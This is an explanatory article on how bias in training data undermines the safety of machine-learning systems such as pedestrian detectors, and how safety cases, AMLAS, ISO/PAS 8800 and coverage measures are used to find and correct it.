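# Detecting and correcting bias in training data as part of safety assurance

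## What bias in a training dataset is and why it is a safety matter

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the people, conditions or true outcomes it should represent. Machine learning models learn from examples, so gaps or slants in the examples tend to reappear in the model's behaviour. This is a nuisance in a system that recommends films but a hazard in one that decides whether a car brakes for a person. Engineers who have to show that the car is acceptably safe must therefore account for the training data as well as the brakes.

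In a car with automatic emergency braking, a camera supplies images, a pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds, and other software estimates whether the car is about to hit that person and, if so, applies the brakes. Developers train the detector on street images in which human labellers have drawn a box around every pedestrian, rather than writing rules for what a person looks like. EuroCity Persons, the public collection that George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) used in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, holds more than 238,200 labelled people in 47,300 images from 31 European cities. A training program runs the detector on an image, computes an error by comparing its boxes with the labellers' boxes, and slightly adjusts the detector's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the error. It repeats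 this across the collection until the improvement levels off.

A model can score well on its own training images by memorising them, so developers hold some data back. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, describe the usual split: one part for learning the parameters, another for choosing the settings of the training program, and a test set for estimating how the model will do on new cases. For safety assurance, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, add a set that the developers never see. They call the data used to build the model "development data", the data for the developers' own checks "internal test data", and the hidden set "verification data". The verification data is used only once the developers consider the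 model fit for release. It is hidden because developers who know which image the model failed on can train it to pass that image without fixing the general weakness.

Researchers usually score a pedestrian detector by its miss rate, the share of real pedestrians it fails to report. Allowing a detector more false alarms lowers its miss rate, so researchers often measure the rate at nine settings, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image, and take the geometric mean, which they call the log-average miss rate.

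### What counts as a bias

Whether a dataset is biased depends on its intended use. Photographs taken at noon are reasonable training data for a shuttle that runs only at noon, but dangerous if used for a taxi that runs through the night. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) similarly treats representativeness as a relation between a dataset and real-world conditions. For a vehicle, those conditions are its operational design domain (ODD), which includes the road types, weather and light in which its makers designed it to operate.

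Statisticians use the word "bias" more narrowly, for the difference between the average value that a method of estimation would give over many repetitions and the true value. A small random sample gives an imprecise estimate without any bias. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces the imprecision, but it does not correct a dataset whose images were all taken in daylight. If the test images also leave out the night, the miss rate that engineers calculate from them is a biased estimate, in the statistician's sense, of the miss rate on the road.

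Unfairness is a judgement about how a system treats people. It can occur without dataset bias, and vice versa. A shortage of foggy images is a dataset bias that wrongs no particular group. A dataset that matches the population exactly will contain few wheelchair users, because few people use wheelchairs, and that alone may make a detector miss them more often. Much of the literature defines data bias by its effect on groups. For example, *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) follows an ISO document in describing data biases as properties that, if unaddressed, lead to systems that perform better or worse for different groups. That definition is too narrow for braking systems, where the weather matters as much as who is crossing the road.

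### Four forms

In the simplest form of bias, a condition is missing from the data or rare in it. George and colleagues tested Pedestron, a pedestrian detector, and YOLO26, a general-purpose one, both trained on only the daytime part of EuroCity Persons. The log-average miss rate rose from 14% by day to 20% at night for Pedestron, and from 15% to 19% for YOLO26. On the "Reasonable" subset, which leaves out the hardest cases, it rose from 4% to 11% for Pedestron and from 4% to 10% for YOLO26.

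Some of that rise is simply darkness, which makes people harder to see whatever the training data. A further run gives a rough idea of how much. After additional training on 4,000 real night images, Pedestron's rate on the night-time Reasonable subset fell from 11% to 7%, and YOLO26's from 10% to 7%. So something like half of the gap came from the data, and the rest remained. (The day and night images show different people, so the split is only approximate.)

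Driving datasets still commonly contain too little night footage, though the problem is well known. Takken and You (2026) report in *NightSteps* that models which predict whether a pedestrian is about to cross still train largely on daytime footage. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) adds that driving datasets over-represent good weather and contain too few children and people with disabilities.

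The second form is label bias, in which labels are wrong more often, or in one direction, for a particular group or condition. If labellers tend to overlook people in dark clothes at the edge of the headlights, those people are treated as background, and training pushes the model towards ignoring people like them. These errors do not average out as random ones tend to. Ceccon and colleagues point out a similar problem in medical records. Patients with poor access to care receive fewer diagnoses, so a model trained on the records learns to classify some sick people as healthy.

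A proxy is an input feature, or a combination of features, that reveals a sensitive attribute, meaning a personal characteristic such as age, sex or skin tone. A first name on a CV usually reveals the applicant's gender, so deleting the gender column achieves little. Street images have no age column, but body height identifies many children. Height is harmless by itself, and a detector could hardly work without it. A proxy becomes a problem when labels or coverage already differ between groups, because a model can then reproduce the difference even if its input doesn't state which group each person belongs to.

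A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label only within the dataset, whereas a proxy reveals something about the person. Zech and colleagues found a shortcut when training models to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Technicians place a small metal token on the patient to mark left and right, and the tokens often looked different at different hospitals. A network could learn to recognise the hospital and predict pneumonia from that, without using the lungs. Blacking out the token would not have removed the shortcut, because in a sample of NIH images, about 36 of the 49 regions into which the researchers divided each image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

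### Why ordinary testing misses it

Held-out test data protects against memorising but not against a bias that the test data shares. When developers split one collection at random, every part has the same gaps and slant. If labellers overlooked people in dark clothes throughout the collection, the test labels omit them too, so the test does not count it as an error when a detector misses them.

The pneumonia study shows how misleading a model's test scores can be. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one; random guessing gives 0.5. A model trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 on patients from a third network, in Indiana. But when tested on each hospital's patients separately, the same model scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai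 and 0.733 at the NIH. Telling the hospitals apart could help the model only when their patients were mixed. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the mixed patients.

Zech and colleagues then produced the effect on purpose. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate fixed while varying the share of pneumonia cases that came from each.

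| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The model looked better to its developers as the bias grew stronger. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, so the fall from 0.732 to 0.641 is uncertain, but the gap between the two columns in the second row is far too large to be due to chance. The same failure recurred with COVID-19. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* describes work by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee on X-ray models that appeared accurate but failed in new hospitals because they relied on confounding factors.

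Pedestrian detectors have shown a similar problem. In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) took detectors trained on Caltech, ten hours of video from a vehicle in Los Angeles, and tested them on CityPersons, which covers 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. One of them, BGCNet, had a miss rate of 4.1% on Caltech and 41.4% on CityPersons. CityPersons is harder, so the fairer comparison is with BGCNet's 8.8% miss rate there after training on CityPersons itself, which is still a nearly fivefold difference. Hasan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to detector designs that suited one benchmark too closely, but in the same comparison the miss rate of a general-purpose detector also rose from 11.2% to 36.5%. Most of that increase seems to come from the narrowness of the Caltech data.

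### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety case.

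Hawkins and colleagues give a sample requirement: when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. The *claim* is that the detector meets this requirement. The *context* sets the conditions under which the claim applies: the ODD, the camera and its mounting, and what the rest of the car does with the detector's output. The *evidence* includes test results and records of how the developers collected and checked the data, and the *argument* explains why that evidence is enough. Because the steps are explicit, a critic can challenge any of them, for instance by asking why tests in Munich support a claim about Naples.

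Much of the evidence that conventional software is safe comes from its specification and code. A reviewer can find and check the line that handles a given situation. The pneumonia network had 6,963,081 parameters, and none of them corresponds to a rule about lungs. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, observes that training data takes the place of a detailed specification. A requirement such as "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to verify. Someone has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden behind a parked car, and how many consecutive misses the braking system can tolerate. If nobody writes this down, the training examples determine it by default, and there may be hardly any examples of rare, dangerous events.

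Burton also sets out formally what the evidence would have to establish. Let *A* be the assumptions about the environment and *G* the guarantee that the output must satisfy. Ideally *G* would hold for every input that satisfies *A*. No one can check every possible street scene, so the working condition is a probability:

P(*G* holds, given that *A* holds) ≥ acceptance level

The probability weights each scene by how often it occurs in the ODD. Nobody knows those weights exactly, so engineers estimate the probability from the failure rate on a test sample. Suppose a detector misses 4% of pedestrians by day and 11% at night, and the acceptance level allows 5% overall. On a test set with 5% of its pedestrians at night, the detector misses about 4.4% and passes. In a city where 30% of the pedestrians it encounters are out at night, it misses 6.1%, which is above the acceptance level. Dataset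 bias can therefore enter a safety case twice, through the data used to train the model and through the data used to test it. This is why the safety argument has to cover the data explicitly, and why AMLAS has a separate argument pattern for it.

### Preventing harm and preventing discrimination

Safety engineers and anti-discrimination specialists work on these problems with largely the same tools. Both count who and what is in a dataset, and both compare error rates between subgroups, which are parts of the data that share an attribute or a condition. Safety engineers want to keep the risk of physical harm acceptable for every foreseeable person and condition, while anti-discrimination specialists want to know whether a system puts people at a disadvantage because of a characteristic such as sex, ethnicity or disability.

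Fairness and safety aims coincide when a model's errors fall disproportionately on a demographic group and injure people. On the road, researchers have found that detectors miss children more often than adults. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical example, a DeepMind model for acute kidney failure built on data from patients who were 93.6% male. If such a model missed more warnings for women, it would be both unsafe and unfair to them. In AMLAS, dataset balance therefore covers gender and race as well as environmental conditions.

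A hazard analysis covers risks that an audit organised around protected characteristics can miss, such as fog or the clothes a pedestrian wears. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports tests of three 2023 cars driven at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the road. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, like a road worker's, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow down under any of the lighting conditions. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. IIHS does not know why the Honda and Mazda systems failed, and the fault may lie in the sensors rather than in any dataset. Even so, a hazard analysis would have had reason to consider road workers, and an audit of protected characteristics would not.

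Safety and fairness also have different acceptance tests. A detector that misses 30% of pedestrians in every group passes a test of equal error rates but is unsafe to use on any road. Another detector might keep every group below the agreed risk limit while missing women twice as often as men. An engineer could accept that on safety grounds alone, though a discrimination lawyer would probably want an explanation. Making the second detector miss more men would equalize the error rates without making anyone safer.

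## Turning hazards into requirements on the data

JAAD is a public collection of street videos filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) considered whether it was suitable training data for a self-driving car operating in Britain, in daylight and changeable weather. JAAD contains no fog, which they counted as a deficiency. A lack of night scenes would not have been one, because the car's operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to drive in) excluded night.

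An engineer who calls a dataset biased needs a stated requirement to measure it against. A data requirement is a checkable statement of what a dataset must contain or how people must label it. Safety engineers start from a hazard and derive a safety requirement for the vehicle and its components, then a requirement for the model, and finally one for the data. Each stage involves assumptions, and a mistake in any of them affects the choice of images.

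### From a missed stop sign to a list of images

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) work through these stages for a stop-sign detector in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, the journal version of AMLAS. The hazard is that the car misses a sign, enters the junction at speed and hits someone. Engineers first decide how many missed signs are acceptable, for instance by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver. If they allow one miss in 100,000 miles and the car passes 100 stop signs every 1,000 miles, it may miss at most one sign in 10,000.

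The camera delivers many frames as the car approaches a sign, giving the detector many chances to find it, so the limit per frame can be much looser than the limit per sign. How much looser depends on the frame rate and on how many detections the decision software needs before it treats a sign as real. The car's top speed and its worst-case braking on a bad road determine how far away detection has to start.

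Paterson and colleagues set three requirements. The detector must find any stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. The probability that it reports a nonexistent stop sign must be below 1% in each frame, because another driver may run into the back of a car that stops for no reason. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The same requirements would apply to a detector that programmers had written by hand.

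The next stage is to express the original requirements in measures that machine learning developers use. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false reports and the accuracy of the boxes, and require at least 0.90 for stop signs. But a detector that never finds 8% of the signs can still score about 0.92 if it makes no false reports and draws good boxes. It would meet the 0.90 threshold but fail the 95% requirement that the threshold came from. Paterson and colleagues do tell developers to show that a model meeting the threshold also satisfies the three original requirements, but it would be simpler to require the 95% directly as well.

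A second model requirement is that the score must stay at 0.90 or above across a set of conditions that are likely to trouble a camera:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | none, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Share of the sign obscured | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

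These levels make 1,728 combinations, though some can hardly occur on a real road. The table leads directly to DR5, the last of five data requirements. For each requirement, Paterson and colleagues illustrate how a developer might argue that the dataset meets it.

| Data requirement | What the developer finds and does |
|---|---|
| DR1: images sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera | The camera differs, but its performance is comparable and its resolution identical |
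| DR2: only road signs found in the UK | The images come from Germany, so staff remove signs that do not apply |
| DR3: boxes that contain the whole stop sign, even where something obscures it | Trained labellers draw the boxes, and someone checks a random sample |
| DR4: equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code | Wildlife warnings are scarce, so the developer merges them into one class, and discards surplus speed-limit signs |
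| DR5: samples of each viable combination of conditions | Heavy rain is scarce, so the developer adds synthetic images |

Some of these answers are weaker than others. Removing German signs from the images does not add the British signs that Germany lacks. Merging the wildlife warnings satisfies DR4 by changing the list of classes, which is harmless only if the car should respond to all wildlife warnings in the same way. DR4 has no visible link to the hazard. It requires equal numbers of images of stop signs and wildlife warnings, although missing a stop sign is probably far more dangerous.

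### AMLAS's four properties

AMLAS groups data requirements under four properties. *Relevance* is how well the data match the intended system's environment and equipment (DR1 and DR2). *Completeness* is how fully the data include the conditions named in the model requirements, and corresponds to coverage. *Accuracy* concerns errors from collecting, processing and labelling the data (DR3). *Balance* is whether each class has enough samples, and AMLAS extends it to features such as weather, gender and race.

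AMLAS illustrates a missing balance requirement with the kidney-injury model described earlier, whose dataset was 93.6% male. Counting the patients in each class would not have revealed the problem, because a dataset can contain equal numbers of patients with and without kidney failure and still contain hardly any women. The developers needed an explicit requirement on gender because doctors would use the model for both sexes.

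Gauerhof and colleagues apply the four properties to pedestrians. Their vehicle requirement is that the car shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this they derive that the detector must find pedestrians when the car is 50 metres away, miss each of them in no more than one frame in five, and place them within 50 centimetres of their true position. The position requirement leads to two rules for labellers. Each box must contain the entire pedestrian, because if it left out an arm, a detector could seem to meet the 50-centimetre limit while breaking it. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that fits, because otherwise labellers could satisfy the first rule with enormous boxes that mark empty road as occupied.

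The 50-metre requirement also means that the dataset must show pedestrians at that distance. JAAD falls short because most of its pedestrians are very close to the car. Gauerhof and colleagues derive the figure by assuming that comfortable braking on a damp road reduces a car's speed by about 20 km/h every second, and conclude that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop. At that rate, however, it would stop in three seconds and about 25 metres. The other 25 metres would be a sensible allowance for detecting the pedestrian and deciding to brake, but the paper does not give that reason. An auditor who only checked the images against the requirement would miss this gap in its justification.

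JAAD also lacked British pelican crossings, people running, people with disabilities and people carrying umbrellas. Its resolution and camera position were acceptable. Gauerhof and colleagues could not judge the accuracy of the boxes, because they found no record of how anyone had checked them. A network trained on JAAD had a log-average miss rate of 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall in the image, and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Small figures are harder to detect whatever the training data, so the shortage of distant pedestrians may explain only part of the difference.

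### The nine properties and lifecycle of ISO/PAS 8800

In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. The specification includes nine dataset properties, and *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives short working definitions of them. The table pairs each property with an example of how a pedestrian dataset could fall short.

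| Property | Evidence to look for | Example of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labelling rules, quality checks, a measured error rate | Loose boxes around people in the dark |
| Completeness | Coverage targets and full metadata | No night images for a car that drives at night |
| Correctness | Data that correspond to the real thing | Simulated rain that looks like camera noise |
| Independence | No leakage between training and test data | Consecutive video frames split between the two |
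| Integrity | Protection against corruption and processing errors | Compression that erases distant people |
| Representativeness | A comparison of the data's proportions with the ODD | 5% of pedestrians at night, against 30% on the road |
| Temporality | A policy for ageing and updating | Filming that ended before e-scooters became common |
| Traceability | Records from which others can reconstruct the dataset's use | No record of which version trained the model |
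| Verifiability | Objective checks, ideally by machine | A requirement for "sufficient" fog, with no number |

Both AMLAS and the ISO scheme include accuracy and completeness. Relevance in AMLAS overlaps with ISO's correctness and representativeness, but in the stop-sign example it determines only which images are included, not their proportions. The nine ISO properties do not list balance separately. Most of the other ISO properties concern how people manage the dataset, which AMLAS covers through procedures such as hiding the verification data from developers.

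Abbaspour and colleagues also examined the published documentation of three driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. They found explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability for all three, but only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness. They found no evidence of independence for nuScenes or Waymo. A developer who reuses one of these datasets therefore cannot rely on its documentation alone to rule out wrong labels or missing conditions.

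ISO/PAS 8800 divides work on a dataset into six lifecycle stages: requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. In the design stage, engineers decide whether to obtain the data from the road, from simulation or by altering existing images. They collect and label it during implementation. Verification tests whether the dataset meets the written requirements, and validation tests whether it is good enough for its intended use. For example, if the requirement is that 10% of images must show fog, a dataset with 10% passes verification but fails validation if the detector needs more. Maintenance continues after release, as roads and traffic change. Engineers carry out a safety analysis during the first three stages and add requirements when they find a gap.

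### Making the requirements measurable

Abbaspour and colleagues recommend four established methods for that analysis. In a hazard and operability study, engineers apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the planned dataset. For example, "no" combined with "pedestrians at night" describes a dataset that lacks them. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to possible causes, such as too few pedestrian examples. Failure mode and effects analysis works forward from a failure, such as a labelling error, to its consequences. System-theoretic process analysis looks for dangerous interactions, for example when conditions on the road come to differ from those in the training data.

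Their worked case study concerns semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. It starts from two requirements: the training and validation data must contain at least 10,000 images, all fully labelled, and no labelled pedestrian may be more than 70% hidden. Reviewers first check that each requirement is worded unambiguously and traces back to a requirement on the AI system. The next check uses test cases. A dataset of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have labels, which reveals that 1,500 missed the labelling process. For the second requirement, a pedestrian who is 70.0% hidden passes, but 70.1% is a failure.

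These checks are measurable, but they do little to detect bias. A dataset of 10,000 labelled images, all of sunny streets, would pass. The paper calls for reviewers to confirm that 10,000 is statistically adequate but doesn't show how, and it doesn't derive the 70% limit from any hazard. That limit also excludes a child who is 80% hidden behind a parked car, a case the dataset should arguably contain.

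Only the last part of the case study derives new data from a hazard. Using a technique called error guessing, engineers use experience with similar systems to identify shadows as a likely problem, because strong contrasts of light can hide pedestrians. They then generate dangerous shadow scenes in a simulator and add them to the test set. Abbaspour and colleagues describe this as evidence that the system meets its safety requirements, but it can be evidence only if the model passes the new tests and the simulated shadows resemble real ones.

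*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It adds that no one has done this for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under some conditions and the driver takes over on request.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows what such a breakdown can look like, using a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The safety assessment allows the system to overlook a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The detector examines 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of them. It therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in 7 or more. If *p* is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses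 are independent of one another, then

P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The probability reaches the limit of 0.0002 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which lowers the probability of failure to about 0.00005.

The size of the test set follows from the margin between those two values of *p*. Pai takes half of it, 0.012, as the largest tolerable error *ε* in the measured miss rate, and allows a probability *δ* of 0.001 that the error is larger. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives the number of images:

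*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

The result is 26,393 independent images from a representative distribution. Unlike the figure of 10,000, this number has a derivation that critics can check.

The weak point is the assumption that the images are independent. Fog, for example, can affect all 12 images of a sign. In the extreme case, a detector that misses one image of a sign misses all 12, and a miss rate of 0.1 per image means a failure in one taxi operation out of ten, 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that real images are not independent, and uses the assumption only to set the requirements, which testers must then verify on realistic sequences. This dependence matters in practice because of dataset bias. If the training data lack a condition such as fog, the detector will tend to miss the same sign repeatedly during a single approach.

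### Representativeness against balance

A representative road dataset contains very few of the events that worry safety engineers most. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is a child running into the road at night. A representative sample of 100,000 labelled pedestrians will include about ten such children. Training reduces the average error, and missing all ten would raise a detector's overall miss rate by only 0.01 percentage points. A representative test set of 26,393 pedestrians, the number in Pai's example, would contain two or three of these children, far too few to give a useful miss rate for them. Adding more of them improves the dataset's balance but makes it less representative.

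The argument for adding them is that risk depends on the severity of harm as well as its frequency, and the average error reflects only frequency. Car makers already weigh both. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scheme of ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic failures in vehicles. The scheme combines severity, exposure and controllability into a safety level from A to D, or none. A very rare hazard that may kill and is hard to control gets level A, while an everyday hazard that causes light injuries and is simple to control gets none.

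Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system performs inadequately even though nothing has broken, as when a detector misses a child. Its initial rating leaves out exposure, so any hazard with severity and controllability ratings above zero needs a further assessment of the remaining risk. The 2026 paper's example is a hands-off driving feature that switches on by mistake on an ordinary road beside a motorway. This hazard gets no safety level under ISO 26262, partly because exposure is low, but it needs the further assessment under ISO 21448. One requirement the paper derives is that the accuracy of the module that recognises permitted roads may differ by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between dry and wet roads. Testers can check this only if they have enough images from each setting, including those that are rare in use.

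The severity of a hazard can justify including more examples of rare cases, but ratings such as "level A" do not determine whether running children should make up 1% or 20% of the training images. Developers have to find the right proportion by experiment, while watching for false alarms.

Departing from real proportions also changes what the test results mean. Imagine a detector that misses 4% of ordinary pedestrians and 40% of children running out at night. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a miss rate of 22%, which describes no actual road. As with the day and night miss rates earlier, testers can recover the rate in use by measuring the two groups separately and weighting them by their real frequencies:

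0.9999 × 4% + 0.0001 × 40% ≈ 4.004%

The overall rate is almost the same as it would be without the children, so a safety case needs to include the 40% as a separate figure. If such children turn out to be ten times as common as expected, the overall rate rises only to 4.036%, but the car misses ten times as many of them.

Reweighting does not work for images that testers picked because they were difficult. Paterson and colleagues want verification data to over-represent realistic problem cases, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. These images help find a detector's limits, but nobody knows what share of real foggy scenes they represent, so there is no correct weight to give them. A developer who needs both a failure probability and a search for weaknesses should keep two test samples, one representative and one difficult, and report them separately.

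Balanced training data can also distort the probabilities that a model itself reports. Suppose developers train a pneumonia model on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, and a hospital where 1.2% of patients have pneumonia then uses it. The model has learned from data in which half of all patients were sick, so its probabilities will be too high. If patients of each kind look the same in both places, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

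odds in use = reported odds × (odds of disease in use ÷ odds of disease in training)

A reported probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The odds of disease are 1 to 1 in the training data and 0.012 to 0.988 in the hospital, so the corrected odds are 4 × 0.012/0.988, or about 0.049 to 1, which is a probability of 4.6%. A pedestrian detector trained on data with extra pedestrians can report confidence that is too high for the same reason, and a car that brakes above a fixed confidence level will then brake unnecessarily more often. Developers can correct the probabilities or move the braking threshold if they have recorded the proportions in the training data and have a reasonable estimate of those on the road.

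## Measuring what the dataset covers

Engineers who have written their data requirements can check many of them before anyone trains a model, using only the data and its metadata (the facts recorded with each image, such as the time, place and weather). These checks take little effort and reveal a missing condition while there is still time to film it. They cannot show whether a shortage of night images will harm the detector; testing that requires an experiment.

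### Counting conditions and combinations

The simplest check is to count the examples of each required condition, but the result depends on what the auditor counts. A pedestrian who waits at a kerb for ten seconds appears in 100 frames of video shot at ten frames per second, so 5,000 pedestrian bounding boxes in night footage may come from only 50 people. The number of separate people or recordings measures variety better than the number of boxes.

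A dataset can match the real-world frequency of each condition separately and still miss a combination of conditions. Suppose 30% of pedestrians on the road are out at night and 10% are in rain. If rain is equally common by day and by night, about 3% of pedestrians are in rain at night. A dataset could match the 30% and 10% figures exactly but include none of these pedestrians, because all its examples of rain come from daytime.

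To find gaps of this kind, auditors divide the operational design domain into cells, one for each combination of conditions, and look for empty ones. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes. They distinguish seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight levels of occlusion, from a fully visible sign to one that is 70% hidden:

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 cells

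The check might reveal that the dataset has no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. AMLAS acknowledges that most practical systems cannot fill every cell. Under its guidance, developers should identify the empty cells and explain why these gaps do not undermine the safety argument.

Full coverage soon becomes impossible because every new condition multiplies the number of cells. Adding four types of road and three levels of glare to the example raises the count from 16,856 to 202,272. Even if the original 16,856 cells were all equally common, a random collection would need about 174,000 images on average to fill them, because the last few empty cells take so long to turn up. Real cells are far from equally common, and one that occurs once in ten million sightings takes ten million sightings on average to appear. Filling a cell guarantees only one image of it, which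 is far too few to measure its miss rate.

A large dataset can therefore leave most cells empty. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) counted the cells filled by data for an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided relative altitude into 100 bands, the pilot's own climb rate into 32, and the time left before the aircraft are closest into 60, which makes 192,000 cells. Their 1.97 million rows of simulated flight data filled 6,455 of them, or 3.4%.

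They then removed cells that they judged unable to lead to a collision. In some, the aircraft are too far apart to meet in the time left. For example, an aircraft that can climb at most 3,200 feet per minute cannot close a gap of 1,500 feet in five seconds. In others, the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Removing both kinds shortened the list of scenarios to simulate and left 76,416 cells, of which the data filled 2.6%. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart is hard to justify, because the system could wrongly tell a pilot to reverse direction and create a conflict in those cells. As Stefani and colleagues point out, a filled cell shows only that someone has tried the system there, not that it behaved correctly.

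An empty cell matters less if the system will rarely encounter it. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way to estimate how often a system will land in cells it has no examples of, without knowing how many such cells exist:

share of future cases in unseen cells ≈ (number of cells seen exactly once) ÷ (number of examples)

If a random sample of 100,000 sign sightings contains 2,000 cells with exactly one example each, about 2% of future sightings will fall in cells that the sample missed. The sample has to come from ordinary driving, because a dataset that engineers have enriched with rare cases gives a wrong estimate.

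Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea in *Blind-Spot Mass* from cells with no examples to cells with too few. They estimate that about 95% of cases in data from 275 hospital admissions fall under diagnosis codes with fewer than five examples. Such a high percentage is unsurprising with so few patients and so many codes, and it depends on how finely the codes divide up illness.

### Settling for pairs

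Since nobody can fill every cell, software testers often settle for covering every pair of conditions, or every group of three. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the *t*-way coverage of a dataset as

CC*ₜ* = (number of valid *t*-way combinations in the data) ÷ (number of all valid *t*-way combinations)

For pairs, *t* is 2. "Light rain, half hidden" is a pair, whatever the sign or the time of day. The road-sign example has six kinds of pair, and adding them up gives

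43×7 + 43×7 + 43×8 + 7×7 + 7×8 + 7×8 = 1,107 pairs

Each image covers six pairs. Covering every pair means showing every sign at every level of occlusion, which takes at least 43 × 8 = 344 images. With a suitable choice of time and weather, those images also cover all the other pairs. Covering every group of three takes at least 43 × 7 × 8 = 2,408 images.

However, 344 images leave 98% of the 16,856 cells empty. A dataset can contain half-hidden signs in light rain, half-hidden signs at dawn and light rain at dawn, but no half-hidden sign in light rain at dawn. If the detector can handle each pair of conditions but fails when all three occur together, such a dataset will not reveal the failure. Engineers can treat pairwise coverage as a minimum and add the larger combinations that their hazard analysis identifies as dangerous.

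A related measure is the share of the *t*-way combinations in one dataset, such as the test data or a log of real driving, that are missing from the training data. A score of 0 means the training data contain all of these combinations, and a score of 1 means they contain none. Auditors can use this measure without listing every possible combination, but it cannot detect a condition missing from both datasets.

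All these counts also depend on someone thinking of the right conditions. To rely less on memory, Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, first build a structured map of the subject (in their case, emergency vehicles and image quality) and then check the dataset against it.

### Where to cut a continuous condition

Distance, brightness and rainfall vary continuously, so auditors have to divide them into bins before counting examples, and the choice of bins can hide a gap. In the previous section's example, a detector had to find pedestrians 50 metres away, but most of those in the JAAD videos were very close to the car. An auditor who used a bin of 20 to 60 metres might find plenty of pedestrians in it and report no problem, even if none were more than 30 metres away. Similarly, a "night" bin may hold thousands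 of images of lit shopping streets at seven in the evening and none of an unlit road at two in the morning.

Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask for a justification of the chosen levels. Bin edges are best placed where the hazard or the camera's behaviour changes, such as the distance at which the car must begin to brake. Auditors can also repeat the count with narrower bins or shifted edges to see whether new gaps appear. Stefani and colleagues recommend narrower bins for the ranges that matter most to safety, although their own example uses a uniform width.

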